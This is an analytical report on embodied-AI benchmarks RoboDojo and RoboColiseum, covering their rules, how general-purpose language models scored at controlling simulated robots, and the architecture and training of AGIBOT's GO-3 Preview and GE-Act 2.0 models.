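Anyone can download the simulated half of RoboDojo, including the starting layouts that determine the main score. Other researchers can therefore repeat a result, but an entrant can also find the layouts in which its robot fails and tune its model to those layouts specifically.

To guard against this, the organisers also run each submitted model on hidden layouts, which don't count towards the published score. If the success rate there differs significantly from the rate on the public layouts, they exclude the entry from the official verified leaderboard. The July rules don't give a numerical threshold for "significantly". A model that had only memorised the public scenes would probably fail the check, but one with a small advantage from tuning could pass.

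Entrants also can't report their own figures. They either hand over a policy that the organisers can run or connect their server to the official system, which sends the pictures, carries out the movements and calculates the score. Both kinds of result are available for one system. Si and colleagues measured a success rate of 51.6% for their system, and the official leaderboard gives it 50.35%. The small difference is some reassurance about careful runs by outside teams.

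For simulation, the organisers require results from three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and publish the average and standard deviation. An entrant can submit three separately trained copies of its model, or one copy that the organisers test three times. Submitting one copy requires less training, but the results don't indicate whether training the model again would give a similar score. Results on physical robots have to cover all three robot types, so an entrant can't use only the Piper and benefit from its bowl tasks.

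For a *verified entry*, the entrant must also release the exact model that was tested, along with its training and deployment code, settings and instructions for reproducing the result, when the result goes onto the official leaderboard. The organisers release the evaluation videos. Companies can still test privately without releasing anything. Results without the required release go into a separate closed-source track, which the organisers label non-official and unverified. This distinction matters for GO-3 Preview's first place because AGIBOT planned to release the model only at the end of 2026.

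When a policy runs remotely on an entrant's own server, the organisers see only the movements it sends back. Until the company releases the policy, they can't inspect it or tell whether it is the one the company describes.

A non-profit foundation called AI MMLab Club maintains the leaderboard, and academic partners are to run the evaluations with it. The rules bar companies from sponsoring, funding or operating the official evaluation, but companies do contribute to the software around it. For example, the team behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model that was second in simulation in early August, contributed to XPolicyLab, which handles submissions to the official leaderboards. The team connected its own model, which every entrant has to do in some form, and this doesn't give it a say in the scoring.

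Like RoboTwin's requirements, the July conditions don't limit what an entrant may use for training. On RoboDojo, this matters most for the Open tasks. The organisers supply no demonstrations of the equation task, but the simulator is public, so a company could record its own. The training code might reveal this in a verified entry, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out in the closed-source track.

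## What RoboColiseum tests and how general-purpose AI models did on it

RoboColiseum, the newest of the three tests, opened on 14 August 2026. It runs entirely in simulation and has 78 tasks with more than 3,000 variations. The organisers divide the tasks among four leaderboards, each for a different ability, and combine the results into an overall ranking. In October they published a detailed trial of general-purpose models, which helps show what a model like GPT-6 Astra can and can't do with a robot arm.

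### Four abilities

机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026), the launch announcement, lists what each part covers.

Instruction Following tests whether the robot finds the right object and does the right thing with it. The instructions involve colour, number, shape, size, category, logic or common sense. For instance, the robot might have to pick up the green block from a row of coloured ones. This takes little dexterity, but the robot has to connect the word "green" with the right part of the picture.

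Spatial Reasoning covers positions, relations between objects, ordering by size or number, stacking and alignment. A robot told to put the small cup to the left of the plate can pick up the correct cup and still fail by setting it down on the right.

In the Robustness part, the organisers vary the background, lighting, materials, camera position, image quality and the robot's starting pose, and they reword the instructions. A robot that can find the green block in good light may have to do it again with the camera moved or part of the lens covered. RoboColiseum's October results give a separate figure for each kind of disturbance. RoboTwin's Hard setting changes five things in the scene at once, so it's unclear which change caused a low score.

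General Manipulation consists of longer jobs, such as opening a door, pouring, scooping, stocking a shelf, sorting packages and tidying a desk. In one task, the robot lifts a pot with both arms. It has to choose where to hold the pot, turn each gripper to fit, and raise both sides together.

智东西's *智象推出具身世界模型HiDream-O1-Embodied，登顶RoboColiseum扰动适应子榜单* (2026) calls Robustness the part generally considered hardest. The article is about HiDream-O1-Embodied, which had just taken first place in Robustness, and later scores suggest that General Manipulation is harder. HiDream-O1-Embodied averaged 0.692 on Robustness in September, or 69.2 out of 100. In October, none of the specialist policies in the organisers' comparison scored above 66.13 on General Manipulation.

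### Sub-steps, scores and the total

The organisers break every task into sub-steps and record which ones the robot completed and where it failed. If a robot grasps a package but drops it on the way to the bin, its developer can see that the carrying needs work. Developers also get a video of each run.

The launch announcement doesn't say how much credit each sub-step gets, or whether the published scores include partial credit. Gemini 4 Argon's October score of 0.56 on sorting packages could therefore be a success rate or a task score.

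The announcement gives no formula for the total either. The published numbers fit a plain average of the four parts,

total = (*I* + *S* + *R* + *M*) / 4,

where the letters stand for Instruction Following, Spatial Reasoning, Robustness and General Manipulation. They would also fit other weightings, so any calculation based on this formula is only an estimate.

The organisers discourage memorisation by keeping training and test scenes separate, randomising the scenes, and including some that differ in kind from the training data. An entrant can have an AI agent download the training data they supply, train a model, check it locally and submit it. Registration and submission take as little as five minutes, and results can come back within 30 minutes.

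Entrants run their model on their own computer and connect it to the platform, as on RoboDojo's closed-source track, so they don't have to upload its code or weights. RoboColiseum publishes the training code and weights for its baseline models, which include Pi0, Pi0.5, GR00T and ACoT-VLA, so anyone can check their scores, but outsiders can't check the scores of models that are kept private. Letting entrants keep their models private has helped to attract them. More than 40 teams had trained or tested models on the platform by the launch, and more than 100 by 20 October.

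### Who built it and who runs it

Public evidence doesn't show whether AGIBOT helped build RoboColiseum or helps run it. The launch announcement doesn't name an owner, operator or funder. A description of the platform as co-built by universities, robot companies and model developers would fit AGIBOT, but also many other companies.

However, strong circumstantial evidence suggests that RoboColiseum's tasks come from AGIBOT's simulator, Genie Sim. The simulator's public documentation, *Genie Sim 3.0*, records an update of 8 April 2026 that added tests for instruction following, spatial understanding, robustness and manipulation skills. RoboColiseum opened four months later with the same four parts, and the details match closely.

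| | Genie Sim, April 2026 | RoboColiseum, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Colour, number, shape, size, type, logic, common sense | Colour, number, shape, size, category, logic, common sense |
| Camera disturbances | Dropped frames, noise, covered lens, changed camera position | Dropped frames, noise, covered lens, changed camera position |
| Manipulation tasks | Opening a door, holding a pot, pouring, scooping popcorn, stocking a shelf, sorting packages, clearing a desktop | Opening a door, lifting a pot, pouring, scooping, stocking shelves, sorting packages, tidying a desktop |
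| Claimed difference from results on physical robots | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

Two research groups might independently choose to test instructions and lighting, but they are much less likely to both choose pots, packages and scooping and then publish the same figure for the accuracy of their simulation. The choice of robots also suggests a connection. In October, the organisers ran one task on robots they call ARX, AgileX, G1 and G2. AGIBOT makes a G1 and a G2, although the Chinese company Unitree also sells a robot called G1.

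None of this proves that AGIBOT is involved. The company publishes Genie Sim's main code under the Mozilla Public License, which lets anyone use and change it, so a university group could have built RoboColiseum from that code without asking AGIBOT.

The question matters because AGIBOT could have an advantage. It has released more than 10,000 hours of simulated training data made with Genie Sim, which competitors can download, but its engineers also have inside knowledge of the simulator's physics, objects and scoring programs. Yao Maoqing, who announced GO-3 Preview's three first places, co-wrote the simulator's paper, *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike RoboDojo's rules, RoboColiseum's launch announcement does not bar companies from running the official evaluation.

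### Connecting a language model to a robot

Interest in general-purpose models as robot controllers grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm the following week, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were very good after five iterations. A demonstration like this shows that a model can do a task, but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

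RoboColiseum's organisers ran a more systematic trial and published their report on 20 October. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They connected the models to the simulated robots with a control framework called Agent2Act.

A specialist policy turns pictures directly into joint movements. With Agent2Act, the work has two stages. The general-purpose model looks at the scene and decides on a goal for the next movement, such as bringing the left gripper to the pot's handle. Agent2Act checks the proposed action, converts it into commands the robot can carry out, and reports back on what happened. The model then chooses its next goal. In symbols,

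*g* = *F*(*o*, *s*, *l*, *h*) and *a* = *C*(*g*, *s*),

where *F* is the general-purpose model, *o* the images and depth measurements, *s* the robot's state, *l* the instruction, *h* the record of earlier actions, *g* the goal, *C* the framework and *a* the resulting movement. The policy is the combination of *F* and *C*. A score for "GPT-6 Astra" therefore also depends on how well Agent2Act does its part.

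According to 机器之心, the four models were tested on the same cases with the same fixed random seeds. They received the benchmark's original instructions with no extra task-specific hints, and RoboColiseum's usual programs scored the results.

Astra, Sol and Opus ran at the "high" reasoning setting, which lets a model think longer before it answers. Argon ran at "medium" because its high setting responded too slowly through the connection the organisers were using. This difference may account for some of Argon's deficit. The specialist policies kept their own training and control methods, so comparing them with the general-purpose models means comparing complete systems.

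### The totals

Two specialist policies had the highest totals on the official leaderboard in the October report.

| Model | Type | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Specialist | 77.54 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Specialist | 76.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 76.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 75.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 70.91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General-purpose | 66.86 |

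HiDream-O1-Embodied comes from the Beijing company HiDream.ai. The company's press release, *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026), describes it as a world model, a model that learns to predict how a scene will change.

Opus and Astra were tied for practical purposes, though 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* treats Opus's 0.29-point lead as a major upset. If each episode counted only as a success or a failure, the organisers would need more than 160,000 episodes per model to show that such a small difference was not chance. Using the same starting scenes for both models reduces that number, but hardly enough to matter.

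Paimon's 1.26-point lead over Opus is also small. By the same calculation, confirming it would take about 8,600 episodes per model. The gap of more than five points between Opus and Sol is easier to trust.

Sol's estimated running cost was lower than Opus's, based on list prices and the amount of text the models processed. A laboratory that has to run thousands of episodes might reasonably choose Sol for that reason.

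### Good at understanding, weaker at handling

The totals are nearly equal, but the models' abilities differ widely. Opus, Astra and Sol each beat the best specialist policy in the organisers' comparison on both Instruction Following and Spatial Reasoning. On General Manipulation, the four general-purpose models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, at least 16.5 points below the listed specialists, which scored between 63.20 and 66.13.

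That best score of 46.70 belongs to Opus. If the total is a plain average, Opus must have averaged about 86 on the other three parts, compared with 81 or 82 for Paimon. Raising its General Manipulation score to 51.8 would then have put Opus first overall, even though every specialist listed scored more than 11 points higher on that part. A model could therefore rank first overall while being clearly worse at handling objects, which is most of what people want from a robot arm.

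The pot task suggests one reason for the gap. With the original instruction, Astra recognised the pot but brought its grippers in at awkward angles. When the organisers added explicit guidance on how to grasp and handle the pot, Astra aimed for the handles, lined up both grippers and held it more steadily. The robot and control software were evidently good enough for the job, but the model had trouble working out a suitable grip for itself. This was a separate experiment and did not count towards the scores.

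Better instructions don't solve every problem. Astra fitted a round block into its hole, but it could not line up the connector with a phone's charging port. It also picked up a network cable but could not plug it in.

Hands with many fingers were harder still. Astra could set target angles for all 20 finger joints of each hand, and it adjusted its fingers and wrists as it went, but it never got a stable grip on a bowl, even when the organisers gave it more information about the position and shape of the fingers and palms. It also failed to take a book from a full shelf.

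Of the four general-purpose models, Opus scored highest on Spatial Reasoning and General Manipulation, and Astra on Instruction Following and Robustness. Argon had the lowest total but did best of the four at sorting packages.

These results fit the split between planning and trained skills that Yao described at AGIBOT's event. A combined system might use Opus to choose the object and Paimon to grip it. RoboColiseum's October ranking does not include a direct test of such a pairing, so it is unclear how much either model would gain.

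### Poor images

Poor image quality, one of the five kinds of disturbance in the October report, was a marked weakness for all four general-purpose models. The organisers randomly dropped frames, covered part of the lens and added noise, then compared each model's score with its result on Instruction Following.

| Model | Loss with poor images |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 26 points |
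| GPT-6 Astra | About 32 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 77 points |

Sol fell from 95.50 to about 18, while Opus still scored about 76. The two scored almost the same on clean pictures, so a developer who tested only in good conditions would not have seen the difference.

One bad result can also distort a ranking. Argon finished ahead of Sol on Robustness overall, even though Sol did better on four of the five disturbances. If the five count equally and the total is a plain average of the four parts, the image-quality test makes up one twentieth of the total. If Sol had lost only 20 points there, as Opus did, its total would have been about 2.9 points higher, which is just over half the gap between Sol and Opus.

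Specialist policies can fail in the same way. In AGIBOT's own tests with Genie Sim, dropped frames cut GR00T-N1.6's score from 61% to zero, Pi0's from 45.5% to 4%, and Pi0.5's from 90% to 74%. Noise and a partly covered lens lowered all three scores much less. These tests may differ in detail from RoboColiseum's, but they suggest that sensitivity to bad images is not specific to language models.

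### Removing feedback, depth and history

The organisers also removed parts of Agent2Act to see how much Astra relied on them. They used ten tasks to test the effects of feedback and depth, and four arrangements of a block-placing task to test the effect of history. 新智元 reports the running times for the feedback test.

| Version of the system | Successes | Average planning decisions | Average running time |
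|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, ten tasks | 90% | 16.7 | 32.50 minutes |
| Without feedback | 80% | 35.6 | 58.26 minutes |
| Complete, four block layouts | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 64.65 minutes |
| Without history | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 131.81 minutes |

The feedback gives the model the distance by which a movement missed its target. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of a block, the model can correct for that error. Without the feedback, Astra still received the new picture and the robot's state, but it had to infer what had gone wrong and needed more than twice as many decisions.

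Without depth measurements, Astra had to estimate distances from colour images, the camera's calibration and the robot's state. Its success rate again fell from 90% to 80%, and its average number of movement steps rose from 118.8 to 158.2. Its average running time fell, probably because it no longer spent time using the depth lookup tool.

The history records what the model has already tried. In the two layouts where Astra failed without it, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating nearly the same placing movement. Without the history, the model has no record of the movement it just tried, and so has little basis for choosing a different one.

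These samples are tiny. With ten tasks, a single failure may account for the difference between 90% and 80%. The history test had two failures in eight runs, and chance alone would put both in the group without history about 21% of the time. The repeated movements are better evidence than the failure count, because we would expect a system with no memory of its last attempt to repeat itself.

新智元 mentions two further experiments. In one, the organisers removed a self-check that compares planned positions with the camera image, and the robot repeatedly grasped objects and lost hold of them. In the other, Astra had trouble positioning the gripper without a description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact.

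The scores don't measure speed, and Astra was slow. It took roughly two minutes per decision and, on average, more than half an hour per task with everything working. RoboColiseum advertises results for a specialist model's entire submission in as little as 30 minutes, and Pi0.5 needed little more than a minute per trial on RoboDojo's physical robots. The tasks differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A shop could not use a robot that takes half an hour to fetch one item, even if it nearly always fetches the right one.

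### Other robot bodies and a physical trial

General-purpose models have a clear advantage when the robot changes, because a specialist policy usually needs more training for a new robot. Through Agent2Act, Astra put away a chess piece with all four robots mentioned earlier. For each robot, the organisers had to supply a model of its joints and the shape of its gripper, and adapt the controls. This was only one simple task, though, and the organisers caution that performance on other tasks may vary from robot to robot.

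Astra also controlled simulated robots that move around. In one scene, the robot drove up to a piece of rubbish, lowered its torso, picked it up, repositioned its base and dropped the rubbish in a bin. In others, it opened a door and went through, or brought a drink from the kitchen to the dining table.

The organisers then connected Astra to a physical two-armed robot, the ARX Lift2, with three cameras. Using only colour images, Astra selected, grasped and placed objects and stacked blocks, though slowly. But when it tried to fold a towel and to fold a garment in half, the grippers repeatedly closed on nothing. It succeeded after the organisers added depth measurements, but they changed some of the guidance at the same time, so the depth data may not fully explain the improvement. In a longer folding task, the robot grasped the corners of a garment but could not complete the folds.

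These physical trials were individual cases without success rates. RoboColiseum's launch announcement reports an 89.5% correlation between simulated and real results, but that figure predates the trial of general-purpose models.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the October scores are of little use for predicting how these would do. Evidence from other robot tests suggests the new models are considerably better. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, credits the two models with rapidly speeding up progress on robot-control benchmarks. In Playground's index, which combines results from several tests, language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every policy designed specifically for robots.

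The gains extend to the kind of work that was difficult for Astra in October. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best policy will beat a reference model. On precision tasks, those odds rose 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable change. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the leading policy now has a success rate of 80% or higher on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved.

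Two days later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced another test, which lets language models learn from experience. Each model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. The general-purpose models in RoboColiseum's October trial had no comparable practice, while the specialists had the benefit of their own training.

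## How GO-3 Preview works

GO-3 Preview predicts how the scene should change and then produces the movements itself, whereas a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra needs a framework like Agent2Act to turn its decisions into movements. AGIBOT calls the design a World Reasoning Action Model (WRAM). According to 网易, it combines understanding the task, predicting the future and producing actions in a single system. Its main components are a visual encoder called CoAE, a planner called SVP and a training method called KASO.

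The fullest technical account of these components is in a paper on another AGIBOT model, *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026). That model has components with the same three names, and Yao Maoqing, who announced GO-3 Preview, is one of the paper's two supervisors. The two models are almost certainly closely related, but GO-3 Preview may differ in size, training data or design details. GE-Act 2.0's results are therefore evidence about the method but don't show how well GO-3 Preview itself performs.

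### GO-1 and GO-2

AGIBOT's earlier models also put an intermediate step between the instruction and the movement. GO-1, from March 2025, used *latent actions*. Videos of people handling cups are plentiful, but they contain no joint angles for a robot to copy. GO-1's developers therefore trained one network to compress the change between two video frames into a short code, and another to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The second network can only do this if the code captures what moved. GO-1 predicts such codes from the camera images and the instruction, then converts them into joint movements. OpenDriveLab reports that adding the code prediction step raised the average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, across five tasks with 30 trials each.

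GO-2 followed in April 2026. CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026) describes the model's aim as connecting planning with execution. As an intermediate step, GO-2 produces an *action chain-of-thought*, a set of rough movements that guide the precise ones, much as language models often work through a problem in sentences. According to AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action*, GO-2 was trained on tens of thousands of hours of interaction.

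### From predicted pictures to movements

In GE-Act 2.0, the intermediate step is a set of predicted camera pictures. If the instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", the planner predicts pictures in which the gripper closes on the cup and carries it to the shelf. A separate network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, then computes the joint movements that would lead from the current pictures to the predicted ones. In symbols,

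*ẑ* = *G*(*o*, *l*, *ε*) and *a* = *D*(*o*, *s*, *ẑ*),

where *G* is the planner, *D* the inverse dynamics model, *ẑ* the predicted pictures in compressed form and *ε* random noise. As before, *o* stands for the camera images, *l* for the instruction, *s* for the robot's state and *a* for the movement.

The inverse dynamics model doesn't receive the instruction, so the word "cup" can affect the movement only by changing the predicted pictures. If the planner predicts a gripper closing on the wrong cup, the arm will probably go to the wrong cup.

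This separation makes more kinds of training data usable. The planner can learn from videos of people, which contain no robot movements. The inverse dynamics model can learn from a robot's failures, because a recording of a robot dropping a cup still shows which movement led to which picture.

### CoAE: compressing the pictures

CoAE compresses a camera picture into a much smaller description. Most models of this type use an encoder from a video generator. Such encoders are designed to reproduce the whole picture faithfully, including details that don't matter for grasping, such as the grain of the tabletop. They also produce a lot of data, all of which the planner must predict.

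CoAE divides a picture of 256 by 384 pixels into 24 squares and describes each square with 512 numbers. The usual encoders divide the same picture into at least 384 pieces. AGIBOT's researchers trained CoAE to reconstruct the picture while matching the output of the existing vision models SigLIP 2, V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3.

They then gave each encoder's output to small networks, which had to either infer a robot's movements from successive pictures or decide whether an instruction belonged to a scene. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

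| Encoder | Pieces per picture | Error in inferred movements | Errors in matching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAE | 24 | 0.0167 | 2.05% |
| DC-AE | 24 | 0.0257 | 2.71% |
| SigLIP 2 | 96 | 0.0314 | 3.28% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 384 | 0.0149 | 4.15% |
| DINOv3 | 384 | 0.0127 | 2.75% |

DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1 preserve more information about movement than CoAE, but they need 16 times as many pieces. DC-AE, which supplied CoAE's starting weights, produces the same number of pieces as CoAE and did worse on both jobs. However, CoAE uses four times as many numbers per piece and had extra training on manipulation videos, so the comparison doesn't show how much the three vision models helped. The movement test also used only 100 test samples, all from one task on a cluttered shelf.

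The instruction test used recordings from AGIBOT's simulator, Genie Sim. The recordings cover colour, number, shape and size, as does RoboColiseum's Instruction Following part. A good result on this test is therefore more relevant to RoboColiseum than to RoboDojo's conveyor or tube rack tasks.

### SVP: predicting the future in one step

SVP takes the instruction and the compressed pictures from three cameras, and outputs six future pictures for each camera. Four cover the next 1.7 seconds and give the inverse dynamics model detail about the coming movement. The other two reach further ahead, usually to the end of the current step, when the cup might be standing on the shelf. An existing vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, processes the head camera's picture together with the instruction, which helps with phrases that depend on the scene, such as "behind the red bowl".

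Video generators usually start from random noise and remove it over many steps. This is slow, but the researchers were mainly concerned about its effect on training. When a movement is wrong, training has to trace the error back through every step to correct the planner, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

SVP needs only one step. During training, the researchers mix a real future *z* with noise along a straight line,

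*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z* + *tε*,

so that *t* = 0 gives the real pictures and *t* = 1 gives pure noise. A conventional generator learns which direction to take at each point on the way back from the noise. SVP learns the average direction *u* over the whole route and covers it in one move:

*ẑ* = *ε* − *u*(*ε*, *o*, *l*).

Predicting in one step may reduce accuracy. *SLIP-VLA* (2026), a paper on a related method, notes that one-step predictors can do worse than versions with several steps. AGIBOT's researchers did not compare SVP with a multi-step version of the same planner, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

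Predicting complete pictures of the future may not be necessary. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) presents a model that uses a video predictor's internal calculations without finishing the video. Its developers tested it in simulation and on physical robots.

After each prediction, GE-Act 2.0 spends about a second carrying out 30 movements before it predicts again. If the cup slips just after a prediction, the robot can't correct for it until the next one.

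### KASO: choosing which predictions to train on

KASO runs only during training. SVP predicts several futures from the starting scene of a recorded demonstration, and KASO selects the one that best fits the recorded movement.

Robots need this selection because most tasks have several correct solutions. The operator may have grasped the cup from the left, while SVP predicts an equally good grasp from the right. If training pairs the predicted pictures with the recorded movement, the inverse dynamics model learns to grasp from the left when the pictures show a grasp from the right. More realistic pictures would not help, because they would still show a different grasp from the recorded one.

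The researchers call this mismatch the *validity gap*. They demonstrated it in a toy simulation with two correct actions, +1 and −1. A simple network trained without selection output the average, 0, which is not a correct action. With a real cup, the same averaging could drive the gripper straight into it.

With KASO, SVP produces four predictions. The inverse dynamics model processes each of them, along with the recorded future, and training uses only the prediction with the smallest difference. In simplified form, the difference for prediction *n* is

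*E*ₙ = ‖*D*(*o*, *s*, *ẑ*ₙ) − *D*(*o*, *s*, *z*)‖².

The formula compares movements and not pictures, so a different shadow on the wall doesn't count against a prediction.

The researchers tested KASO by removing it. They trained the same pretrained planner and inverse dynamics model together in three ways on 300 hours of data and ran each version on a physical G2 robot.

| Joint training | Picks up a small block (25 trials) | Picks up the named object out of four (40 trials) | Touches only the named object (40 trials) |
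|---|---|---|---|
| On movement errors alone | 12% | 27.5% | 87.5% |
| With the components' original training goals added | 12% | 22.5% | 95% |
| With the original goals and KASO's selection | 40% | 37.5% | 95% |

The last two rows differ only in whether selection was used. Over both picking tests, selection raised successes from 12 to 25 out of 65, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The robot touched the right object equally often with and without selection, so the gain came from better grasping and lifting. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on RoboTwin, and it is unclear how much KASO adds to a leaderboard score.

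### Training data

AGIBOT's researchers trained GE-Act 2.0's planner on 39,000 hours of video with instructions and its inverse dynamics model on 32,000 hours of robot movement. They then trained the two together on 30,000 hours. The data come from AGIBOT's G1 and G2 robots, simulation, public robot datasets and videos of people. One version of the G1 supplied more than half of the joint training data.

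AGIBOT links GO-3 Preview to AGIBOT WORLD 2026, which 网易 describes as a "million-scale" dataset from physical robots. The company presented the dataset in April as the open-source data layer beneath its simulator and models, and has released it in stages. The first batch of the third release, on 31 August, contained 11,430 recordings of 14 kinds of task and more than 98,000 labels, according to 钛媒体's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD第三期强化学习数据集，首批开放超1.1万条交互轨迹*. If "million-scale" counts recordings, this batch is about 1% of the whole.

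### Post-training

*Post-training* is further training that makes a broadly trained model more reliable at particular jobs. 路 reports AGIBOT's claim that GO-3 Preview improves with scale in pre-training, in post-training and after deployment. It isn't clear which post-training methods the company used or how much data it used for them.

The August release indicates what data AGIBOT has for this purpose. 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026) describes three kinds of recording: demonstrations by human operators, a robot's own attempts, including failures, and attempts in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The last kind keeps both the mistake and the correction. The tasks include opening a door with a key and plugging in a network cable, which Astra failed to do in RoboColiseum's October trial.

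AGIBOT intends these recordings for *reinforcement learning*, which makes a robot's more successful behaviour more likely. A pass or fail provides little guidance, so the labels mark progress, errors and when a human took over. Researchers can use these labels to train a *reward model* that scores each part of an attempt.

KASO should also help with reinforcement learning, because a policy that has kept both the left and the right grasp has more options to try. This is only a prediction, since the researchers tested GE-Act 2.0 without reinforcement learning.

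### How performance grows with data

GO-1's developers found that its performance rose predictably as they increased the training data from 9,200 to a million recordings. The results fitted a power law with a correlation of 0.97, but the developers used only three dataset sizes, too few to establish the shape of a curve.

The evidence for GE-Act 2.0 is much stronger. The researchers varied the amount of joint training data and tested each resulting model on 100 physical tasks, with ten trials per task on each of two robots. The scenes, lighting and objects were new, and the models had no extra training for the test tasks.

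| Data for joint training | Success rate on the G1 | Success rate on the G2 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The G2 evidently benefited from recordings of other robots, because it improved even though the version tested supplied less than 2% of the data. The table doesn't completely isolate the effect of data, because the runs did not all use the same amount of computing. All four models also started from the same pretrained components, so the model in the first row wasn't trained on only 300 hours of data.

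Success rates tended to be higher for skills with more relevant training data, with a correlation of 0.80 across 19 groups of skills. On the fitted curve, ten times as much data corresponds to a rise in success rate from 10% to about 44%. The largest model succeeded in 76.7% of wiping trials on the G1 but only 3.3% of sweeping trials, although the motions are similar. Its training data contained 824 hours of wiping and 65 hours of sweeping. Harder skills may also be rarer in the data, so the amount of data may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

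The robot also did poorly on a type of instruction that was rare in its training data. Phrases that identify an object by its place in a row, such as "the second cup from the right", made up 0.13% of the training instructions. In picking trials that used them, the robot reached the correct object and no others 13% of the time. RoboColiseum's Spatial Reasoning part also tests ordering, so AGIBOT could probably raise its score there by adding more training examples of this kind.

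网易 reports that AGIBOT scaled up both the data and the model for GO-3. The GE-Act 2.0 experiments varied only the data, so they don't show how much a larger model would help.

### One model or several tuned copies

For simulated tests, AGIBOT's researchers trained GE-Act 2.0 further on each test's own demonstrations. After training on RoboTwin's 50 tidy demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 88.5% of Easy episodes and 81.5% of Hard ones.

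They did the same for LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes one feature of the scene at a time, much like RoboColiseum's Robustness part. GE-Act 2.0 scored 94.1% to Pi0.5's 78.4% when the camera position changed, but only 60.5% to Pi0.5's 94.1% when the background changed. The background result is surprising because GE-Act 2.0 did well on RoboTwin's Hard setting, which also changes the background. It suggests that a policy that works with unfamiliar backgrounds in one simulator may not do so in another.

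If AGIBOT prepared GO-3 Preview in the same way, three differently trained copies earned its three first places. That would be normal practice, but a buyer who downloaded the base model would have to repeat the extra training to get the leaderboard performance.

It is also unclear whether GO-3 Preview trained on test tasks beyond those the organisers supply. GE-Act 2.0's training data included simulated recordings. AGIBOT's own simulator, Genie Sim, closely resembles RoboColiseum, so training in it could have prepared a model for that leaderboard, even unintentionally.

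GO-3 Preview's size is uncertain too. GE-Act 2.0 has about 5.8 billion parameters, or weights, counting Qwen3.5-2B but not CoAE. The release planned for the end of 2026 would confirm the size, but we can't tell from weights alone what a model was trained on. A verified RoboDojo entry would be more informative, because it has to include the training code.

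## GO-3 Preview's scores and its rivals

AGIBOT announced three first places but apparently no scores. The launch reports by 张, 网易 and 齐 give GO-3 Preview's ranks, but not its score on any of the three leaderboards or a breakdown by ability. Rival models' scores set a minimum for its own, but they don't show how far ahead it finished.

| Leaderboard | GO-3 Preview's likely score in late October | Closest known rivals | First in early December? |
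|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, simulation | Success rate above 50% on a separate track, or roughly 32% to 36% on the main leaderboard | Two other entries above 50%, or VPP2 at 32.26% | Not on the main leaderboard |
| RoboTwin | Above 77.8% in the Easy setting, if Fast-WAM still held second place | Fast-WAM, 77.8% in August | Unclear |
| RoboColiseum | Above 77.54, if the table of 20 October had not changed | Paimon, 77.54; HiDream-O1-Embodied, 76.92; Claude Opus 5.5, 76.28 | Unclear |

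张 reports results from AGIBOT's own tests. On 100 tasks covering 20 kinds of skill, with no extra training for those tasks, GO-3 Preview's average success rate rose from 13.4% to 56.4% as AGIBOT increased the training data. In a second experiment, making the model larger raised the rate from 56.2% to 73.2%. GE-Act 2.0, a related AGIBOT model, also started at 13.4% in a 100-task test on the G2 robot, but reached only 31.1% with the most data. If the two tests are the same, GO-3 Preview is much stronger than GE-Act 2.0. The figures don't include any rivals, so they can't support a claim to first place.

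### Which RoboDojo ranking?

Gao and colleagues' table for the end of October gives the best clue to the RoboDojo score. It has three entries with success rates above 50% in simulation, including one from AGIBOT. Si and colleagues' system had a success rate of 50.35% on the official leaderboard, so if AGIBOT's entry is GO-3 Preview and it came first on that leaderboard, its success rate was above 50.35%.

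环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reports a later result, in which WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview was first on RoboDojo's main simulation leaderboard by 1 December with a success rate of 36.05%. A model with 36% can't lead a ranking that also contains three entries above 50%. The organisers may have removed those entries, but they are more likely on a different list. RoboDojo has an Agent track, for systems in which a model makes decisions and calls tools, and a closed-source track, for results without a public release.

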